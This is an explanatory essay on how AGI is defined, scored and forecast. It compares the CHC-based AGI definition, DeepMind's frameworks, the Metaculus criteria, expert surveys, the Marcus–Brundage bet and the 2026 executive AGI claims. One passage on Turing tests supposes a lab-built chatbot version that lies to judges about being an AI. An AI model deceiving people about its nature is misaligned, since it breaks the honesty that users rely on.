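| Visual processing | Tell which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down speech recorded in a noisy place | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Pick the larger of two numbers as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Fourati gives GPT-5's total as 58%, but the domain scores in the current paper add up to 57%.

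On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points. A model earns 2 of them if it gets at least 86%, the human level, on a public set of logic questions. Another 4 points depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. The puzzles come from two private sets and are presented both in pictures and in words. For each form, a model gets 1 point if it does at least as well as the average person and 2 if it reaches the 90th percentile. Theory of mind, which means working out what other people know or believe, is worth 2 points, and planning is worth 1. The last point is for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning and is told only whether each answer was right. GPT-5 scored 7, losing the card-sorting point and 2 of the 4 points for the matrices.

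*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates this definition highly for specifying its comparator, the well-educated adult, and for building on a century of work on human tests. But the pass marks are based on different groups of people. Full marks on the matrices require a score in the top tenth of the population, and the top mark in the school exams often corresponds to the best fifth of those who took them. The speed tests require only the performance of an average educated adult. The visual processing tests include producing a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no adult can do unaided. This task is defended as a rough measure of the capacity to turn an abstract idea into an image.

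"A Definition of AGI" sets 100% at the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, so even a well-educated person, such as a lawyer who has forgotten calculus, would score lower. GPT-5's 57% is a share of the available marks, not of an ordinary graduate's ability.

### Why both models scored zero for storing memories

To test long-term storage, a tester gives the model something new to remember, such as a short story, the names of several strangers or an invented cipher. The model then goes through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences. Afterwards, the tester asks about the material in a new session, with internet search and other external tools switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 failed every part because their weights were fixed after training and nothing carried over from one session to the next.

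Users often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting everything it needs into one very long prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses a strong working memory to hide the gap. It takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds on weeks of experience. They don't consider database search a full substitute for long-term memory either, and suggest a component that keeps adjusting the model as it learns.

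Adam Khoja, one of the authors, expects this to be the hardest gap to close. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott write that it is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and that one about as large as the first reasoning models would be enough. They expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps, some of which were wide. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in a factual quiz, where the definition allows less than 5%. It scored 59.7% on a spatial navigation test, where the pass mark is 90%.

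Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that scores zero on memory storage can't get above 90%, so to pass 95% a model would need more than half the marks in that domain, even with full marks in every other domain.

The project's website lists scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 only, so the definition has no official result for any model from 2026. Anyone who scores one will first have to decide whether memory software counts as part of the system. OpenAI's software for GPT-6 Astra, which made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, compresses earlier work for the model to use later. If a similar program saves a phone number in a file and retrieves it two days later, a tester could call that either the system's memory or an external tool.

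### Adding strengths and weaknesses together

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the points, which is the same as taking the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, so high scores can make up for low ones. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, penalizes low scores much more heavily, and a single zero makes it zero. The minimum uses only the weakest domain's score. The table shows how much the result depends on the method.

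| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| All ten at 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

GPT-5 has the same arithmetic mean as a system that is mediocre at everything, although the two would be useful for quite different work. Fourati objects that such a score makes a model look general even if it completely lacks an essential ability. Reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and learning depends on storing what one has learned, so excellent mathematics can't compensate for lacking either kind of memory.

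Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages:

score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 low scores pull it down further. For two scores of 90 and 10, the results are 50 at p = 1, 30 as p approaches 0, and 18 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

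These figures depend partly on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes a geometric mean 0, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth and reports 16% for GPT-5, whose true geometric mean is 0. Using one billionth instead would have given about 8%. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But those scores are percentages of puzzles solved, while the 24% is an average over ten domains, so the similarity between the numbers doesn't show that 24% is realistic.

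The geometric mean has the opposite fault to the arithmetic mean, because it is too sensitive to a single score near zero. As the table shows, it rises from 0 to 39% if memory storage improves from nothing to almost nothing. People with severe amnesia are also a difficult case for the strict rules. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of new facts or events, yet he scored above average on an IQ test. A rule that gives him almost no general intelligence seems wrong. But he needed care for the rest of his life, so his high average was misleading too.

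Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They warn that a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be "functionally impaired". They provide the total score for convenience and recommend publishing the whole profile with it. They weighted the abilities equally because nobody knows which ones matter most in a machine, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

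Even with equal weights, the score depends on how one divides the abilities. McGrew's older list treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If the AGI definition did the same, leaving nine equally weighted domains, GPT-5 would score about 61%. The problem recurs inside each domain. GPT-5 gets 6 out of 10 for hearing and speech although it scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds in words.

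Deciding whether a system qualifies as AGI requires a pass mark as well as a rule for adding up its scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads the definition as requiring human-level performance on every ability, which would make the total irrelevant. This reading is closest to the definition's wording, but it would disqualify a system that had poor musical judgement and could do everything else on the list. The same paper points out that the definition doesn't settle whether it is enough for a system to perform well on tasks it is given. A system could get full marks on such tasks without ever setting itself a goal.

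### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) classifies a system as narrow or general and separately rates how well it performs. The ratings run from "emerging", which *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) describes as the level of an unskilled person, to "superhuman", which means better than everyone. A general chatbot can therefore rate near the bottom of the scale, far below a narrow but superhuman chess program. According to Todd, the 2025 update of the framework still classed the best systems as emerging AGI, not yet competent AGI.

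The framework leaves the tester to choose the tasks, the human results to compare against, and the number of tasks a system must pass. Some of the tasks have to test how well the system plans and judges its own work. The verdict also depends heavily on the framework's choice to compare systems with skilled adults. A system with basic Finnish would translate Finnish better than most adults in the world, but worse than nearly every professional translator.

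In March 2026 the company published a second framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which addresses some of these omissions. It lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and helped devise the formula for universal intelligence, co-authored both frameworks.

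Under the protocol, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who represent the population and have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of these adults the system beats in each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results.

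| | *Levels of AGI* | *A Definition of AGI* | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Skilled adults | A well-educated adult | Adults who finished secondary school |
| Tasks | A wide range, not listed | Ten domains with sample tests | Ten faculties, many tests still missing |
| Result | A level | A percentage and a profile | A percentile for each faculty |
| Condition for AGI | Depends on the level chosen | Implied to be 100% | Not stated |

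The 2026 framework reports a separate result for each of the ten faculties, which avoids the argument over averaging across them, although testers still have to combine several tasks into a score for each one. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in any faculty is likely to struggle with some real work. One above the median in all ten would do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They don't say which of these would be AGI, and they want further checks even on a system at the 99th percentile.

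Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is hard, because people's abilities are uneven too. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would. A system that did so would be more evenly capable than most of the people it was compared with. The 99th percentile is also hard to locate precisely, since only about ten people in a sample of 1,000 score above it.

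No real system has a profile yet. The three profiles in the paper are invented, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), which has the same title as the paper, announced a public contest to build the missing tests. Until those tests and the human results exist, no one can use the framework to judge a system.

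DeepMind's two frameworks and Hendrycks's definition could also rate the same machine differently. The 2026 framework tests the whole system, including its built-in tools, and scores memory by how well the system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. A chatbot that saves notes in a file might therefore do well there and still score zero for storage under Hendrycks's definition. Burnell and colleagues recognize that, under their approach, a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet, so they want to decide which tools to allow for each test and give people the same ones.

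### Leaked questions and training to the test

*A Definition of AGI* takes many of its pass marks from public benchmarks, so it has their weaknesses too. Bean and colleagues found evidence of validity for only about half of the benchmarks they reviewed. They published a checklist for benchmark designers and warned that weak tests can mislead policy as well as research.

Contamination is a more specific problem, in which test questions end up in the text a model learns from, often by accident. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of problem without having seen the answers, and a benchmark has 1,000 of these problems. If the model has memorised the answers to 200, it will get those right and solve about 560 of the other 800, so it scores 76%. It would then reach a pass mark of 75% that it would have missed without the leak.

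Hendrycks and colleagues propose rewording the questions, or using similar new ones, to see whether the score falls. This would expose the memorised answers in the example. It works less well when a company has trained a model on thousands of similar questions, because the model may have learned that type of question without getting better at anything else. Keeping the test private helps with leaks, but a company can still train a model on its own imitations of the questions.

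Subasioglu and Subasioglu object more broadly that any performance test mixes ability with exposure. We don't consider an adult unintelligent for knowing nothing about a subject they have never encountered. A model's score, whether low or high, may show only whether the subject was in its training data. Outsiders can't correct for this, because companies don't publish the data.

The objection is weakest for general knowledge, because those tests are meant to measure whether the test-taker has met the material. It is also weaker for tests that supply new material and check what the test-taker does with it, such as the card-sorting and memory-storage tests. It is strongest for mathematics and logic, where a model can appear to work out an answer when it is recalling a practised solution. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics on the definition's pass marks, several of which refer to public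 problem sets.

The paper responds to worries about benchmarks mainly by defining tasks rather than datasets. It usually treats a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, and a tester can replace an old benchmark with a better one. This should help the definition outlast particular tests, but testers in 2025 and 2028 may use different questions and get scores that aren't comparable. Where the instructions are vague, the paper lets people grade a system themselves and leaves others to decide whether the grades are reasonable. Two careful judges could therefore reach different totals for the same model.

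### Whether human abilities describe machines

CHC theory describes how test results vary among people, and the pattern may differ among machines. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the "general" in general intelligence refers to the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on others. Most definitions of AGI instead count how many things a system can do.

Krakauer looked for the same pattern in 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025, treating the models as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Many scores were missing, but every pair of the eight benchmarks with enough data was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.82. For 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores. In people, the figure is typically 40–60%. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found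 about 66% in a set of 591 models.

These correlations don't show that machines have more general intelligence than we do, because the models aren't like a random group of people. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and that alone produces strong correlations. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Most models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and companies work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac thought the results showed "achievement", meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

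The pattern also seems to have weakened. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the differences among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that reason at length. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised. The last group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence at most.

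Hendrycks and colleagues note that on-the-spot reasoning predicts people's results on many other tests, but may not do so for AI. They therefore give it no extra weight and test each domain separately, using CHC theory as a checklist of things people can do. This means their method doesn't require machines to have a g factor. The approach is reasonable, and GPT-5's profile supports it, since an examiner who saw only its mathematics scores could not have predicted that it couldn't retain a name until the next day.

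But a test may not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person, as the checklist requires. On the matrices, according to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when the puzzles were described in words than when they saw the pictures. Models also did much worse on ARC puzzles after an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic, a difference that people would barely notice. The models probably lost marks for reasoning because they saw the pictures badly.

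One way to check is to see whether several tests of the same ability agree, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends for mathematics benchmarks. Researchers would then have to show that the ability matters outside the tests. They have long had evidence that g predicts people's performance at work and in education, but Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established how a weakness in each of their ten faculties affects a machine's performance on real tasks.

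## Forecasting questions that must say when AGI has arrived

Burnell and colleagues could publish their framework without deciding which profile would count as AGI, but forecasters can't leave that open, because someone eventually has to judge whether they were right. They need written conditions for settling the question, called resolution criteria, that a stranger can apply. If two strangers reach different verdicts from the same evidence, nobody can score the forecast.

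The investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026* on 8 October with nine predictions for the next 12 months. The last is "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions each year, and it rated two of the previous ten right, five partly right and three wrong. But the AGI prediction has no definition to grade it by, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?").

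### Metaculus' question on weakly general AI

Metaculus is a website where members forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. Its older AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened on 18 January 2020. According to a 2023 copy of the question's text, a single system must meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. GPT-4.5 did better than the human players in five-minute games, but its interrogators were students and paid volunteers. That result may not count, because Metaculus' administrators have interpreted the condition as a test by reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest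 of the four conditions because it is the only one in which the system faces an opponent.

The system must also score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader has to know something about trophies and suitcases to work out that "it" means the trophy. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the schemas in 2012 as an improvement on the Turing test. Language models have since reached human-level scores on them.

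In mathematics, the system must match the 75th percentile of students on an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages. In 2016 that took 600 out of 800, and OpenAI reported 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. But the 2023 text also requires that fewer than ten SAT exams were in the training data, which outsiders can't check.

The last condition requires a system to learn Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error, because a player must make many correct moves before earning any points. Go-Explore, a program by researchers at Uber, got through the game in 2018, but it needed more than a billion frames, while 100 hours of play at 60 frames a second is about 22 million. As of December 2026, no general model appears to have publicly met this condition, although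 results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 suggest that some models could.

In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. But these are three different models, and Metaculus requires one "unified" system. Nobody appears to have published a test of a single system on all four conditions.

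"Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or name the objects it sees in the game. The rule excludes four specialised programs behind one menu, but it may not exclude much else. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, a forum comment, gives the hypothetical example of GPT-5 trained specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would handle all three and could talk about them, so it would count as unified without being any more general than before.

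### Metaculus' question on general AI

The other question drops the words "weakly" and "typical", and sets conditions that at least some people can meet. The conditions are given in full in a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

| Condition | What the system must do | Public results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
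| Turing test | Pass for human for two hours, with text, images and audio, against judges told to expose it | No published trial in this form |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions | No known demonstration |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Met; leading models reached about 90% in 2024 |
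| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a benchmark named APPS at the first attempt | No prominent recent score, though probably within reach |

This system must also be unified, and again nobody appears to have tested one on every condition. The conditions vary in difficulty. Meeting the robotics condition would require a robot with fine motor control, while the knowledge test is now so easy for leading models that it hardly distinguishes them.

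Both questions provide all four parts of an operational definition, including a judge. If people disagree about whether a system counts as weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. A developer's "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria can also settle either question without a demonstration, but an announcement that it has built AGI wouldn't be enough.

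### How the criteria decay

The American inventor Hugh Loebner founded the Loebner Prize in 1990 and offered $100,000 and a solid gold medal for the first program that could convince people it was human. Marvin Minsky called it a publicity stunt. Loebner died in 2016, and the last contest was held in 2019, before Metaculus tied its question to the silver medal.

The end of the Loebner Prize left forecasters without an official result to point to. In September 2021, Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*. Only five people forecast it, with a median answer of July 2031, and it resolved as "Ambiguous". On another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026*, 791 forecasters put the chance at 60%. As of December 2024, that question was closed but not yet resolved.

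The SAT also changed in 2024, when American students moved to a shorter digital version, so there are no new exams of the type the question requires. The old ones have been online for years, which makes it hard to find a model that wasn't trained on them.

Nobody has much reason to run the remaining tests, either. In Epoch AI's discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one researcher says that most benchmarks saturate within months. Companies then report newer, harder ones. A laboratory whose model can write large programs gains little by publishing its score on old interview problems, and even less by showing that the model can play a game from the 1980s.

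Preparing a model for a Turing test takes extra work that a laboratory may not want to do. Companies train their chatbots to admit that they are AIs and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge can expose one by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting a polite refusal with a safety warning. Someone would have to prepare a version that lies about being an AI, which might bring unwelcome publicity.

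Metaculus can fix a question's criteria by editing them, but this changes what people are forecasting. The general question used to require an average of 90% across 57 subjects and at least 75% in each. By February 2026 only the average remained, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. A system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and zero in the last would average 90.4%. It would meet the new requirement but not the old one, so people who gave a date under the old wording were predicting something harder.

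### Why the dates are still in the future

Metaculus combines its members' forecasts into a median date, with even odds that the event will come before or after it. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for the weakly general system, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* quotes a later forecast, with a median of 18 October 2025. Both dates have passed without the question being settled.

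| Source and date | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

By early December 2026, about 1,900 people had answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and their median forecast was 15 April 2030.

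These dates are compatible with executives' claims that AGI is already here, because the executives aren't claiming that AI has met conditions such as assembling a model Ferrari with a robot. Requiring several conditions at once also pushes the date back. If each of four conditions independently had an 80% chance of being met by a given year, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A better model helps with most of the conditions, though, so they aren't independent and the real effect is probably smaller.

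The answer to the question about weakly general AI is supposed to be the date when the system and its capabilities were first described in public, even if the judges approve it later. If someone proves in 2029 that a model announced in September 2026 meets every condition, the correct answer might be September 2026. But if nobody runs the tests, the question may stay open however good the models are. Forecasters therefore have to predict what laboratories will choose to demonstrate as well as what their models can do.

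### Predicting the criteria or the idea behind them

It isn't clear how many forecasters are answering the question as written. Some do read the detailed criteria. On Manifold, one trader bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified system requirements. Others may read only the title and give a date for AGI in whatever sense they have in mind.

Metaculus shows the factors that members consider important for the general question. In early December they included a war over Taiwan, regulation, funding and a forecast by the AI Futures Project that an "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027. None was about a Turing test, a robot or APPS. The listed factors could all affect when someone meets the criteria, but a forecaster who had read only the question's title would also find them relevant.

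On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the time from weak AGI to superintelligence. When the median for weak AGI was September 2027, the median for this gap was 28 months, which puts superintelligence around January 2030. The median for general AI was November 2030, ten months later. Adding two medians doesn't necessarily give the median date for superintelligence, and far fewer people answered the question about the gap. Still, it would be strange to forecast superintelligence before a machine that can pass for human and assemble a model car, unless forecasters expected the tests to lag far behind the technology.

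Metaculus could check whether forecasters are using the written criteria by asking for a separate date for each condition. Anyone who expects general AI in 2030 but doesn't expect a robot to assemble the model Ferrari, which is one of the conditions, until 2034 either hasn't noticed the contradiction or is forecasting something other than the written criteria.

Forecasting against exact criteria also has a drawback. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that forecasting sites are constantly "gaming resolution criteria", so that people who come with an ordinary question get the answer to a technical one. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator not wanting to call the system that meets Metaculus' criteria AGI. So few people traded that the figure means little, but the market separates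 meeting the criteria from being AGI, which Metaculus' median may mix together.

### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys

Wording makes a large difference even when the respondents are experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

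The forecast chance reached 50% by 2047 in the 1,714 answers about tasks, but only by 2116 in the 774 answers about occupations. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) found the gap among 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, and it appeared again in a 2022 survey.

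| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differed. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may have imagined physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have predicted adoption despite the instruction not to. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

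The forecast also changed with the form of the question. Some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than humans, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability of this happening by certain fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

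An older forecasting tournament shows a similar effect. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, when one system would meet a list much like Metaculus'. The list included the two-hour Turing test, the knowledge questions and the programming problems, but had Montezuma's Revenge in place of the robot. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports a median of 2060. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or transform the world as much as if it had. The survey group was larger and had no incentive to be accurate, but the gap is big enough to suggest that superforecasters didn't equate passing the tests with replacing workers.

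### A panel that votes on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel uses a much stricter definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, judged against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

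This definition specifies much that OpenAI's charter leaves open, such as whom the system must outperform and at what price. Testing it would be expensive because someone would have to compare the system with top professionals in every office job. The institute avoids this expense by counting AGI as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree that it exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates are earlier than they would be without that assumption. For an expert who sees a 20% chance of no AGI this century, the overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under the assumption reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Under the assumption, the experts gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057.

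Predicting a vote also differs from predicting the thing people vote on. A panelist might believe that the criteria will be met in 2035 but that colleagues will take until 2040 to agree. Answers about votes are also easy to misreport. A panelist who expects 30% of the panel to say that progress was rapid is not giving a 30% chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its account of an earlier survey, in *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out a mistake of this kind.

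The same 2026 survey included a question that a published measurement could settle. Experts predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success would take people about 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. Forecasters can learn from such a result within weeks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but the panel can't find out until its members vote.

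### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

A bet can deal with some of these problems by giving people more discretion. On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI methods, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on how many of ten tasks AI could do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* sets the threshold at eight tasks.

| Level | Tasks |
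|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
| The most accomplished people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

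If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At face value, those stakes make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* were far more doubtful, giving him a 17% chance in January 2025.

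The bet handles neglected tests better than Metaculus' questions do. A task counts if it is feasible at a modest cost, for example a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if no company has bothered to do it. The two men must agree on the judges, who can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, but not ten separate systems. With criteria this flexible, a stranger who applied them couldn't be sure of reaching the judges' verdict.

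Some conditions are still precise. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proofs task, Marcus and Brundage clarified that an AI would succeed by converting all 20 of 20 papers from different areas into a form computers can check, provided that the proofs rely only on mathematics that is already in that form, or nearly so. The requirement that a screenplay be "of Oscar caliber" has no comparably precise test.

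As of December 2026 there is no official count of how many of the ten tasks AI can do, because the judges don't rule until after the deadline. Marcus had predicted that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. He returned to the tasks in September 2026, writing in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that machines still make things up and can't do some things the best human writers can. The proofs task now looks within reach, since AI systems have converted very long proofs into a form that computers can check. The tasks about films, novels and legal briefs also look close, but their wording requires reliability, which one good demonstration wouldn't show.

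A reader objected that the tasks go beyond AGI, because hardly anybody can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Requiring only eight of the ten tasks doesn't remove this difficulty, since probably no living person could do eight. An AI that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete only six tasks and still need two of the four hardest. If it also managed the proofs, it would still need the book, the screenplay or the discovery.

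The list would therefore be far too strict as a definition of AGI. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight would be "strong evidence" of generality, so a system that does fewer could still be general. If the judges count seven, Marcus will win the bet, but the result will be weak evidence about whether the AI is as capable as an educated adult.

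## The declarations of AGI in September 2026

Forecasters and people who bet on AGI have to write down in advance what would count as AGI. The two executives who declared in September 2026 that it had arrived gave no criterion, so nobody could check their claims the way the judges of a bet would.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model was a "generational leap" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. OpenAI mostly demonstrated work inside ordinary software. Astra formatted a legal contract, and OpenAI said it could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and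 taken about 75 minutes. Brockman didn't say what score on any test separates AGI from earlier models.

Brockman explained his view at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He praised Turing for replacing a vague question about intelligence with an operational definition. He offered none for AGI, which he called "this blurry thing" because people have their own definitions. OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That standard depends on public opinion, which Turing designed his game to avoid relying on.

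The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. This was the closest he came to giving a criterion. Under it, a saved file counts as memory, though it might not count in the storage tests of *A Definition of AGI*.

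Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

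Huang had said something similar at least twice that year. In March, according to Fortune (2026), he said "we've achieved AGI", using a definition based on building a billion-dollar company. In late August he told investors that Nvidia had "achieved AGI", then almost immediately dismissed the milestone as "senseless", according to the news site AInauten. If AGI had existed since March, it could not have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang meant different things by the term. Only the March statement came with a criterion, which an observer could test by looking for such a company.

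Nvidia has a large financial interest in the claim. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia processors would come online next. The Next Web points out that this interest doesn't make the claim false. Readers could have judged the claim without judging Huang's motives if there had been a published test.

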